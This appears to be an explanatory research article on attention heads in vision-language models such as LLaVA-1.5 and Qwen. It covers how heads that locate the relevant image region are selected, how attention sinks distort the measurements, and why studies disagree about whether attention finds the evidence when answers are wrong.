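# Attention heads that find the right image region when a vision-language model answers wrongly

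## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image as well as text and answers in text. If the model is open, outsiders can run it and inspect its internal numbers, so researchers can record which parts of the image it uses while it produces an answer. The components that take in this information from the image are called attention heads. A few of them locate the object a question is about quite reliably, often even when the answer is wrong. Researchers disagree about what fails in those cases.

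In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) showed BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, a picture for which the correct answer was the word "moma". BLIP-2 answered "ama". Zhang and colleagues took the near miss as a hint that the model had located the word but failed to make out its letters. When they cropped the picture more and more tightly around the word, the model answered correctly. One near miss proves little, since a language model can also get close to the right string by guessing. But information about the word's letters was lost or went unused somewhere between the pixels and the answer, and finding out where requires knowing the stages in between.

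### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many of these experiments, is simple enough to follow stage by stage. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from three parts: a vision encoder called CLIP, a small connector network, and a language model called Vicuna, with either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

The software first converts the image to a square of 336 by 336 pixels. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the image to a square and then resizing it. Software can instead pad a rectangular photograph with empty margins, which keeps the edges that a crop would remove. Anyone comparing the model's attention with a box drawn on the original photograph has to account for which method was used.

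The encoder then cuts the square into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for whole images. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches of P by P pixels, yields HW/P² patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each side of the square holds 336/14 = 24 patches and the whole image holds 576. Each patch starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). The encoder turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors then pass through 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP.

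The patch vectors then go through the connector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer network. It converts each one separately into a vector of the length that the language model uses for words. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that this length is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. The resulting 576 vectors, one per patch and still in grid order, are the image tokens.

Inside the encoder, every patch can read from every other, so information about an object could in principle end up in any image token. Neo and colleagues tested where it ends up in LLaVA-1.5 by overwriting selected image tokens with an average token and checking which objects the model stopped mentioning when asked to describe the picture. Overwriting the tokens at the object's own position, about 13 on average, removed 33% of the objects that the model had named before. Including the immediately neighbouring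 tokens, about 33 in all, removed 72%, while overwriting 40 random tokens removed only 2%. The information therefore sits at the object's position and about one patch around it, so it makes sense to lay the tokens out as a picture again. The test covered one fairly small object at a time in uncluttered photographs, and naming an object is less demanding than reading the lettering on it.

BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model that answered "ama", shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and uses a larger connector, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors. Each gathers information from the entire image, and none corresponds to a fixed place in it. The language model receives only the 32 outputs. For one of the encoders used in *BLIP-2*, this reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768. Later models pass more image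 tokens to the language model. In the experiments of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5, takes up to 2,880 image tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of varying resolution.

### From image tokens to the first word

The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question tokens as one sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the sequence passes through 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position by adding the combined output of the layer's attention heads and the output of a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only the attention heads move information from one position to another.

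Attention heads in the language model let each position use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. Because the image tokens come before the question, their vectors there are the same whatever the user asks about the picture. The model therefore has to select the relevant region at the text positions that follow.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, such as the most probable one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process to generate the next token.

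The attention head itself comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head computes three vectors from each token's current vector, using three separate learned projections: a query, a key and a value. Take one reading position with query q, and let kᵢ and vᵢ be the key and the value of token i. With d for the length of the keys, the head computes

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

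output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

The product q·kᵢ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The exponential and the division turn these scores into positive attention weights aᵢ, one for each token i, that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. An attention map is the weights on the image tokens laid out on the 24 by 24 grid. Text tokens also receive weight, so the weights in the map usually add up to less than 1.

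The first formula does not use the value vectors. An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose a head reads from three image tokens, one on the lettering, one on the wall beside it and one on the sky, with scaled scores q·kᵢ/√d of 2, 1 and 0. Each value vector has two entries, the first counting in favour of the answer "moma" and the second in favour of "ama".

| Image token | Attention weight | Value vector, first case | Value vector, second case |
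|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 0.67 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Wall | 0.24 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Sky | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output of the head | | (6.7, 2.4) | (0, 9.1) |

The output favours "moma" in the first case and "ama" in the second. The weights are the same in both, so the attention maps are identical, with the lettering getting by far the largest weight. This can happen in a real model because separate projections produce the key and value from the token's vector. A change in that vector may leave the key's match with the query almost the same and still alter what the head copies. *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical scans, explains that the weights determine where the model reads and the values determine what it reads there.

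The layer combines the head's output with the outputs of its other heads, projects the result and adds it to the vector at the reading position, which later layers keep changing. These steps, which turn information taken from the image into generated words, are the readout. A head may copy the right content and still have no effect on the answer if other heads or the feed-forward networks raise the score of a different word by more.

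### Whose attention a map shows

Each text position has its own query, and therefore its own attention map, in every head of every layer. Where a model "looks" thus depends on the position chosen. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the input text, because information flows forward and that token can carry the meaning of the whole phrase. Zhang and colleagues use the starting answer token, a fixed token after the question from which the model generates its first word. Zhao and colleagues record attention at each position of the answer as the model writes it. These positions are close together when the answer is one word, but later positions in a long answer may attend to quite different parts of the image.

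A second choice is whether to average the attention weights over many heads or use a single head. Zhang and colleagues average over all heads of a layer. When Kang and colleagues averaged across layers and heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they got a sparse, noisy map of little use for finding the object. Certain single heads, which they call localization heads, marked it clearly, such as the 24th in the 14th layer. An averaged map that misses the object is therefore weak evidence that no head found it. A clean map from one selected head, however, doesn't show what the other heads in the layer were attending to.

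Attention to BLIP-2's 32 image tokens doesn't show where in the picture the model is attending, so Zhang and colleagues also record how strongly each token attended to each image patch inside the connector. They multiply these weights by the model's attention to the tokens to get a map of the picture.

Even an accurate map of attention from the final position shows only part of how information about the image reaches the answer. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from that position to the object's tokens and their neighbours, in groups of layers, on 100 questions with LLaVA-1.5. Blocking layers 15 to 24 did the most damage of any group, reducing performance to 82% of its normal level. Blocking all layers reduced it to 67%, so the model kept much of its performance with no direct path from the object to the position that produces the answer. Presumably the information travels through other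 tokens, such as those of the question, which can still attend to the object and which the final position can attend to.

### Terms for the experiments, and three views

Researchers judge whether attention fell on the right place by comparing it with the evidence region, the part of the image that human annotators marked as containing what the question asks about. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts every patch in the grid that overlaps an annotated box as evidence.

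The usual overlap score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If an attention map marks 30 patches, the evidence region covers 20, and 15 patches are in both, the IoU is 15/35, or about 0.43. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. Attention maps have no sharp edges, so the score also depends on how much attention weight the researcher requires for a patch to count as marked.

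Grounding means tying words to the image region they refer to and basing the answer on that region. A model can tie the words to the right region without basing its answer on it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as the colour of an object, from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the fact is present there in recoverable form, though the model itself may make no use of it. Masking a head means switching it off during a run to see what the model can no longer do. It tests use where a probe tests presence. (The word "mask" also turns up in this literature for the outline of an object in an image, which has nothing to do with switching anything off.)

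There are three competing views of why the model answers wrongly. Zhang and colleagues hold the resolution view, that the model attends to the right place but its image tokens lack the needed detail. The readout view, which Liu and colleagues sum up in their title, is that the model has the needed detail but loses it, or other information overrides it, before the model answers. The content view is that attention maps show where a model reads but cannot show whether it perceived anything there. The work of Zhao and colleagues is closest to this view.

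## How a few heads that locate the object are found

Kang and colleagues rank the heads of a vision-language model by two criteria, without training or annotated boxes. A head that locates objects should give a good part of its attention to the image, and that attention should form a compact cluster, because the patches of an object usually lie next to each other.

Kang and colleagues run the model on 1,000 random examples from the training set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators identified one object with a short phrase, such as "giraffe on the far right". They give the model the photograph and the phrase, and take each head's attention map from the last token of the phrase. They leave out the first two layers of the language model because early layers are known to work differently from later ones.

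### Attention sum and spatial entropy

The attention sum of a head is the total weight that the reading token gives to the image tokens:

S = Σᵢ aᵢ, over all image tokens i

Kang and colleagues average S, which lies between 0 and 1, over the 1,000 examples for each head and sort the heads from lowest to highest. Most heads have low averages, so the sorted curve is nearly flat before it bends upward. They set the threshold where the curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B this is 0.24, so a head passes if about a quarter or more of its attention goes to the image. In six other models, the bend was between 0.18 and 0.42.

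For the heads that pass, the next measure is how scattered the map is. A patch counts as marked if its weight is above the mean of the map. Marked patches that touch, diagonally or side by side, belong to the same cluster. If the clusters are C₁ to C_N, and pₖ is the share of all marked patches that lie in cluster Cₖ, the spatial entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here are two invented maps on a grid of 5 by 5 patches, each with six marked patches:

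```
One cluster        Three clusters
. . . . .          # # . . #
. # # . .          # . . . #
. # # . .          . . . . .
. # # . .          . . . . .
. . . . .          . . # . .
```

In the first map, one cluster holds all the marked patches, so p = 1. The entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The second map has clusters of 3, 2 and 1 patches, which are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the marked patches. Its entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.333 × 1.099 + 0.167 × 1.792, or about 1.01 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

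The formula measures only how the marked patches divide into clusters, so a connected blob covering half the picture and a single marked patch in a corner both score 0.

### Selection frequency

A compact cluster on the wrong object also scores 0. If the phrase names the cat and a head forms a compact cluster on the dog, neither measure detects the error, because neither uses the object's location.

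Kang and colleagues look for heads that are consistent across examples. In each of the 1,000 examples, they take the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the threshold. A head's selection frequency is the share of examples in which it is one of the ten. A head that follows the text should form a cluster nearly every time, since every phrase refers to a single object, while a head that forms one only because of something peculiar to one photograph will drop out in most others. They use the three heads with the highest selection frequency to locate objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 24th head of the 14th layer ranks first and the 13th head of the same layer ranks second.

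The ranking depends little on the settings. Kang and colleagues varied them in four models, and each model's top three heads stayed the same with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8, and with 1 to 14 heads taken per example instead of ten.

Consistency is only indirect evidence, because a head that always attended to the most conspicuous object, or to the same corner, would also score well. So Kang and colleagues checked the ranking against annotated outlines of the objects, which they had not used to produce it. They computed the average IoU between each head's marked patches and the object's outline, then compared the order of the heads by IoU with their order by selection frequency. The rank correlation (1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated) was above 0.7 in every model. This comparison covers only heads with a selection frequency of at least 1%, so it gives little information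 about heads that overlap well with the object but have scattered maps, which the procedure would miss.

### Boxes from three heads

To predict a box, Kang and colleagues slightly smooth the maps of the three heads, add them together, mark the patches above the mean and draw a box around the largest marked region. The box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

By this test, the three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B located the object for 86.5% of the phrases in the RefCOCO validation set. Shikra-7B, which builds on the same language model but was fine-tuned to output boxes, reached 87.0%. GroundVLP, the best earlier training-free method in the comparison, reached 65.0%. Across ten open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, three heads per model reached between 73.2% and 87.2%.

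The heads could also locate objects that were described indirectly, for example by their use. On the validation set of ReasonSeg, a benchmark of such descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an overlap score of 52.4, compared with 52.3 for LISA-7B, a model fine-tuned to outline objects. This matters for question answering because questions often don't name the relevant object.

When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to write the box coordinates itself, its boxes were correct for only 2.9% of the phrases in RefCOCOg, a related collection with longer descriptions. The boxes from its three heads were correct for 82.3%. So a model's attention can contain a location that its output does not. But writing coordinates is a special skill, and a model that lacks it may give the wrong coordinates even when it has located the object. The gap could be much smaller for ordinary questions.

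Kang and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributes. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on the RefCOCO validation set for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Measure used to choose heads | Same three heads for every image | Three heads chosen afresh for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

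The low scores in the first two rows make sense given what each measure leaves out. The attention sum doesn't measure where in the image the attention goes. Entropy alone can favour heads that hardly attend to the image, because each map is compared with its own mean. For example, a head that gives the image 1% of its attention can still have a compact map.

In the last row, choosing heads separately for each image lowers the score by almost 20 points. Those heads also had high attention sums and compact maps, but in many images their attention was evidently clustered on something other than the object. Choosing the heads that are selected most often across images removes much of that error.

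Adding heads beyond the first few does not help. Kang and colleagues measured this on outlines, which they obtained by passing the predicted box to the segmentation model SAM. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the overlap score was 71.7 with one head, 76.1 with three, 76.0 with four and 65.7 with five. All ten models lost between 4 and 13 points from the fourth head to the fifth. They suggest that extra heads add noise or redundancy, which is plausible but doesn't explain why different models all drop at the fifth head.

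### Attention sinks and newer models

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the selection and ran it on six models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. For RefCOCO, they asked where the described object was. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, they asked whether an object was present or what colour it was.

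They also used a different test, pointing accuracy, which is the share of questions for which the highest point of the map lies on the object. For comparison, they picked the three heads that had the highest pointing accuracy on a separate set of questions with annotated objects.

| Model and questions | Random patch | Kang and colleagues' selection | Same, without the first quarter of the layers | Three heads chosen with annotations |
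|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RefCOCO | 0.207 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 0.168 | 0.191 | 0.725 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RefCOCO | 0.228 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 0.198 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.761 |

The first row broadly confirms the original result. In the second row, the same model with different questions does barely better than chance until the early layers are excluded. Excluding only the first two layers was evidently not enough, because on COCO the selection still included a head from layers 2 to 5 in five of the six models.

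For Qwen3-VL-8B, selecting heads by shape does worse than a random patch, and excluding more early layers changes nothing. The last column shows that this model has heads that locate the object, but the selection doesn't find them.

A likely cause is the attention sink, a token that draws much attention whatever the question is. When Fu and colleagues averaged the attention of all heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the map peaked at the top-left image token for 89% of the COCO questions. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) warns that a method that relies on the amount and concentration of attention, as Kang and colleagues' does, can wrongly treat such tokens as evidence relevant to the question.

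In an invented example, a head in a model with 576 image tokens gives 0.5 of its attention to one corner token and spreads 0.2 evenly over the other 575. Its attention sum is 0.7, well above 0.24. The mean weight is 0.7/576, or about 0.0012, and each of the other tokens gets 0.2/575, or about 0.0003. Only the corner token is above the mean, so only it is marked and the entropy is 0. If this happens in every photograph, the head's selection frequency will also be high.

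Gandikota and Bau (2026) report in *Gaze Heads* that the code Kang and colleagues released also discards heads whose attention is concentrated on the bottom row of the image, a rule specific to LLaVA. This is only a partial safeguard against sinks, because it would miss one in the top-left corner. Fu and colleagues list no such filter in their version, which may have made it weaker on LLaVA-1.5 than the original code.

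A single sink can also make a map fail on pointing accuracy, which depends only on the highest-scoring patch. Fu and colleagues therefore also report the probability that a patch on the object ranks above a patch elsewhere, which would be 0.5 by chance. The selected heads of Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.827 on RefCOCO. Their combined map is thus higher on the object than over most of the picture, even though its highest point is nearly always somewhere else.

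### Selecting heads by other criteria

A more direct way to rule out heads with a fixed target is to keep the picture and change the question. Gandikota and Bau did this with strips of six comic panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and scored every head by how much it attended to that panel. A head fixed on one corner scores low because it attends to the right panel for at most one of the six questions.

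Gandikota and Bau then applied Kang and colleagues' selection method to the same strips. The two methods shared only one of their top ten heads. They shared 26 of their top 100, out of 1,152 heads in the model, where chance would give about 9. Part of this disagreement may come from how Gandikota and Bau adapted the older method. They averaged each head's maps over all six questions before computing the entropy, so a head whose attention correctly moved from panel to panel would get a map spread across several panels. Still, which heads count as locating the object depends partly on the criterion used to select them.

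Researchers also disagree about whether one small set of heads suffices for every phrase. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes scoring heads separately for each phrase. The rationale is that different heads ground different phrases in the same image. Kang and colleagues, however, lost 20 points when they chose heads afresh for each image. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the newer method suppresses sinks and weights the maps gradually instead of keeping three and dropping the rest.

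*Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the task of finding the part of an object used for an action, such as the handle of a cup. It reports that a few selected heads generally did worse at this than all layers and heads combined. The selected heads were those whose maps best matched the outline of the whole object. That may be the wrong test for finding a handle, because heads that are good at locating whole objects can be poor at locating their parts.

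### Choosing among candidate boxes

The shape of an attention map may also indicate whether a particular output is right. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-3.5-8B, two open models that can write box coordinates themselves. The objects covered between 0.1% and 1% of the image. Each model produced ten answers with some randomness, and the researchers used its attention to choose among the boxes, a method they call attention-based candidate selection.

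They first trained a small network to predict a box's IoU from the attention maps recorded while the model wrote the four coordinates. Predicted and actual IoU had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 on COCO, so the maps contained a good deal of information about the box's quality.

They analysed this network and found that the middle and later layers mattered most (layers 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and that attention there was more concentrated for accurate boxes. This led to a simpler rule that doesn't use the network. For each coordinate, they identified the three heads whose attention entropy differed most between good and poor boxes. To choose among new candidate boxes, they rank them by the average entropy of those heads, once per coordinate, and take the box with the best total rank.

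Their entropy treats each patch's share of the attention as a probability and ignores which patches are neighbours, unlike the spatial entropy that Kang and colleagues use. If the six marked patches in each of the grids above held equal weight and all other patches held none, both maps would score log 6, or about 1.79, even though their spatial entropies differ. The measure instead distinguishes attention on few patches from attention on many. The heads come from a search that used annotated boxes, so the rule needed labels to set up, though applying it requires no trained component.

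The table gives the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. In the first column, the model gives a single answer, taking the most probable token at each step. The other two columns use ten answers sampled at the lowest of the three levels of randomness that Yang and colleagues tried.

| Model and image collection | Single answer | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
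| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Objects365 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, COCO | 49.1 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, Objects365 | 21.9 | 24.8 | 25.5 |

Entropy alone gives small gains, and in one case none. Some of the improvement for InternVL-3.5 is unrelated to attention, because its single answer often contained no valid box. Taking the first valid box among the samples already gave 50.8% on COCO, and a majority vote on the coordinates gave 53.8%, slightly more than the entropy rule. The entropy rule does more than favour small boxes, since always taking the smallest candidate gave much worse results in both models.

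Attention can therefore help tell a good box from a bad one, though the rule based on concentration alone captures only part of what the trained network does. Writing a box is also a special case because the correct output is itself a location. To give an answer such as "moma", the model must find the region and then extract something else from it.

### Tests on phrases rather than answers

The evidence for localization heads comes almost entirely from referring expressions, phrases used only to pick out an object. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues gave the model such a phrase and examined its attention. The model had no question to answer, so the 86.5% figure does not measure how often the heads find the evidence when the answer is wrong. Other researchers have measured that on questions the models answered incorrectly.

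Selecting heads by shape also doesn't show whether the model depends on them. Masking can test this. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), masking a set of heads chosen by a different method caused the model to misplace its boxes.

Localization heads can also fail. In one photograph, the phrase "third from right" referred to a banana in a row. A localization head in LLaVA-1.5-13B attended to both the third and the fourth banana from the right, and the predicted region was wrong. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the model struggling to pinpoint exact locations, but it could equally be a failure to count. Spatial entropy would not reliably flag this error, because attention on two bananas that touch in the grid forms one cluster and scores 0. Although the attention map was in roughly the right place, the model could still have answered a question about the third banana by describing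 the fourth.

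## Measurements of attention when the answer is wrong

Two studies compared models' attention on questions they answered correctly and questions they answered wrongly. Zhang and colleagues used photographs that contain text, and Liu and colleagues used such photographs as well as documents, receipts and infographics. In both studies, the models attended preferentially to the evidence region whether or not the answer was correct. Other researchers measured attention differently and found that the relevant region received little of it.

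### Correcting for attention sinks

Zhang and colleagues used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The dataset marks the pieces of text in each picture but not which of them answers the question, so they drew boxes by hand around the answers to the 5,000 validation questions. They kept the 4,370 questions whose subject appeared only once. For example, they dropped a question that asked what drink was on sale if the picture had two different cans. They tested BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, all from 2023.

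Raw attention weights are a poor guide to what a question is about because of attention sinks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that these sinks may occur because transformers use some tokens as registers to collect information about the whole image.

Sinks outside the image are fairly easy to handle. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), a study of models given documents along with a picture, excludes all tokens before the image when computing the image's share of attention. A sink among the image tokens does more harm because it raises the average that researchers compare the evidence region against.

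To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues run the model twice on each picture, once with the question and once with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the two attention maps patch by patch:

relative attention of patch i = aᵢ(question) / aᵢ(generic instruction)

A sink draws about the same attention both times, so its relative attention is close to 1. The division also removes attention that an object gets just for being conspicuous. From these values they compute the attention ratio:

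attention ratio = relative attention summed over the evidence region / average of that sum over all boxes of the same size

This invented example uses a grid of 3 by 3 patches. The first two maps show attention weights in percent, and the top-left patch is a sink.

```
Question        Generic instruction     Relative attention
30  2  2        30  2  2                1  1  1
 2  2  3         2  2  3                1  1  1
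 2  4  6         2  2  2                1  2  3
```

The evidence region is the last two patches of the bottom row, where relative attention adds up to 5. A box of that size fits on the grid in six places, with sums of 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Their average is 2.67, so the attention ratio is 5/2.67, or about 1.9. With raw attention, the evidence region adds up to 10 and the six boxes to 32, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Their average is 10.2, so the ratio is 0.98. The correction moves the evidence region from just below average to well above it, and the difference is entirely due to one patch that has nothing to do with the question.

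The size of the ratio is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite Markov's inequality, under which at most 1/k of the boxes can have k or more times the average attention. For a ratio of 1.9, this guarantees only that at most about 53% of boxes get as much attention as the evidence region, though in the example only one in six does. When the ratio is barely above 1, the inequality guarantees almost nothing about the evidence region's rank.

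Relative attention measures how a question changes attention, which isn't quite the same as where the model attends. A patch whose share of attention rises from 0.01% to 0.05% scores 5, and so does one whose share rises from 2% to 10%. The measure can also miss a region that the model does attend to. If a picture contains a single large sign, the generic instruction probably draws attention to it already, so a question about the sign may leave its relative attention near 1.

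### Right and wrong answers on TextVQA

Zhang and colleagues averaged attention over the heads in each layer and computed one ratio per layer. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also have several attention layers in the connector, so for these models they paired each language-model layer with each connector layer. This gives 144 ratios for BLIP-2 and 192 for InstructBLIP, compared with 32 for each of the other two models.

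In all four models, the average ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers, and attention to the correct region was similarly strong for right and wrong answers. Both kinds of answer were common, with accuracy over all the questions averaging about 23% for BLIP-2 and 65% for Qwen-VL.

Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the resolution view. The attention ratio is evidence only about whether the models find the region, so the claim that they can't make out the details there depends on other experiments, mainly with cropped images.

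### Attention by layer in newer models

Liu and colleagues used VisualCoT, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the evidence for each question. They compared the average attention per evidence token with the average per other image token, again layer by layer and averaged over heads. Their plots cover six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families. They did not divide by the attention measured with a generic instruction.

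Early layers attended mostly to the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 6 to 11 paid little attention to the image, with no clear pattern. Deeper layers, such as 16 to 26, focused on a few small areas that matched the evidence. Even in these layers, image tokens received less attention on average than text tokens. Across the models and datasets, the deeper layers gave evidence tokens more attention than other image tokens, including when the model answered wrongly.

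Sinks are unlikely to explain the result of this comparison unless they fall on the evidence region. A sink usually lies outside that region, where it raises the average for the other tokens and makes the evidence look less favoured. Conspicuousness is a more serious worry, because text that answers a question may attract attention whatever the question is, and there is no way to tell without a second run.

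Liu and colleagues also measured how well each layer's attention separates evidence from the rest of the image. They used AUROC, the probability that an evidence patch gets more attention than a patch elsewhere (50% by chance), as Fu and colleagues did for objects. They used 100 TextVQA examples to select the best tenth of each model's layers, then tested those layers on all four datasets. The table compares them with a method that uses only the final layer.

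| Model | Number of layers | Selected layers | AUROC, selected layers | AUROC, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 83.6 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13 to 16 | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 85.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49 to 53, 55, 56 | 79.1 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 81.2 | 58.2 |

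The final layer does worse in every model, and in the smaller Gemma model it is barely better than chance. Part of the gap may come from the method, which turns the final layer's attention into a mask of relevant and irrelevant areas and so discards differences in attention within each area. The best layers are near the middle in LLaVA and closer to the end in Qwen2.5-VL, while in Gemma good layers recur every few layers. Using the same layer for all models will therefore underrate some of them.

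These scores cover right and wrong answers together, and they vary by dataset. The selected layers scored between 88 and 92 on TextVQA but between 73 and 84 on infographics. Selecting the layers on TextVQA examples favours that dataset, but TextVQA also scores highest when all layers are averaged. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured attention on the kind of image where it appears to work best.

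### Studies that found little attention on the target

In *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026), Ou, Wan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used part of GQA, a collection of questions about everyday scenes, and recorded attention in the final layer, averaged over all heads. Let a be the average attention per patch of the target object, v the average per patch of the whole image, and r = a/v. Their score is

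R = ½ (1 + tanh(log r))

which simplifies to r²/(1 + r²) if one ignores a tiny constant that they add for stability. It is 0.5 when the target gets exactly the image average, 0.8 when it gets twice the average and 0.2 when it gets half. In the grid above, the two evidence patches average 5% and all nine patches average 5.9%, so r is 0.85 and the score is 0.42.

Ou and colleagues report consistently low scores for all the models they tested. They found that models with higher scores answered more accurately, and concluded that misplaced attention is a primary cause of errors.

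The second finding can be reconciled with the earlier studies. It is a correlation across models, with one average score and one accuracy for each, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers within a model. A newer model may well have both sharper attention and better accuracy than an older one, even if neither model's attention differs between right and wrong answers.

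Ou and colleagues also reduced the attention that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to the relevant region for 100 GQA questions. The model answered 14 correctly with normal attention, 11 with half, 10 with a tenth and 3 with none. Attention to the region evidently helped it get those 14 right. The test provides no evidence about the other 86 questions, which the model got wrong with normal attention.

In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) asked models to count how many times a blue line and a red line cross in a picture, with answers from 0 to 5. They divided the average attention on the patches that contain a crossing by the average over all image tokens, which is r in the notation above. For both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, r was below 1. They suggest that too little attention to relevant image tokens in the final layers may cause wrong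 answers.

The paper's own fine-tuning results complicate this. Ordinary training on the task raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 28% to 49% and that of Qwen2.5-VL from 48% to 63%, yet r stayed below 1 in both. It rose above 1 only when the models were also trained to attend to the crossings, which brought accuracy to 56% and 70%. More attention to the crossings went with better counting, but after ordinary training Qwen2.5-VL answered most questions correctly even though its measured attention to them was below average.

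All four studies average over heads. They differ in most other respects:

| Study | Questions | Position that attention is recorded from | Layers | Correction for sinks in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Text in photographs | Start of the answer | Each layer | Division by a generic instruction |
| Liu and colleagues | Text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics | Start of the answer | Each layer | None |
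| Ou and colleagues | Everyday scenes | All generated tokens | Final layer | None |
| Esmaeilkhani and Latecki | Crossings of two lines | Last token of the answer | Final layers | None |

The choice of layer probably explains a good part of the disagreement. *ConFoThinking* (2026) tests this more directly, using models that first write the coordinates of the relevant region and then answer. It examines cases where the answer was wrong and the written box had an overlap (IoU) of less than 0.1 with the true region. In layers where the model combines image and text, attention favoured the true region. Toward the last layers, it could drift to the wrong box the model was about to write. In those cases, someone looking only at the final layer would conclude that the model had never found the right region.

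Even so, the final layer sometimes attends to the right region. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes an altered Audi logo with five overlapping circles instead of four. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five in its final layer but answered "4". The paper gives several such cases but doesn't measure how common they are.

The position from which researchers record attention also matters. If the answer is a single digit and they record attention from that digit's own position, the model has already produced the digit, so the recording can show at most what the model attended to afterwards.

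This problem is larger for models that write out their reasoning first. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length before answering. They compared the attention that selected heads gave to the evidence with the attention those heads gave to an equally large piece of background. When the model was about to state a visual fact, such as the name or number of the objects, the evidence got about 75% of the combined attention. At the final answer it got 50%, so the heads no longer favored the evidence. By then the model could take the answer from its own text. Averaging over all generated tokens, as Ou and colleagues do, mixes a few informative positions with many that have little to do with the picture.

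As the grid shows, sinks could explain the values of r below 1 in the two contrary studies, but nobody has recomputed those results with relative attention. The task may matter too. Attention could actually be worse for a crossing of two lines, which is a few pixels of an abstract drawing, than for a word on a sign, which these models have seen many times in training.

### Averages and individual questions

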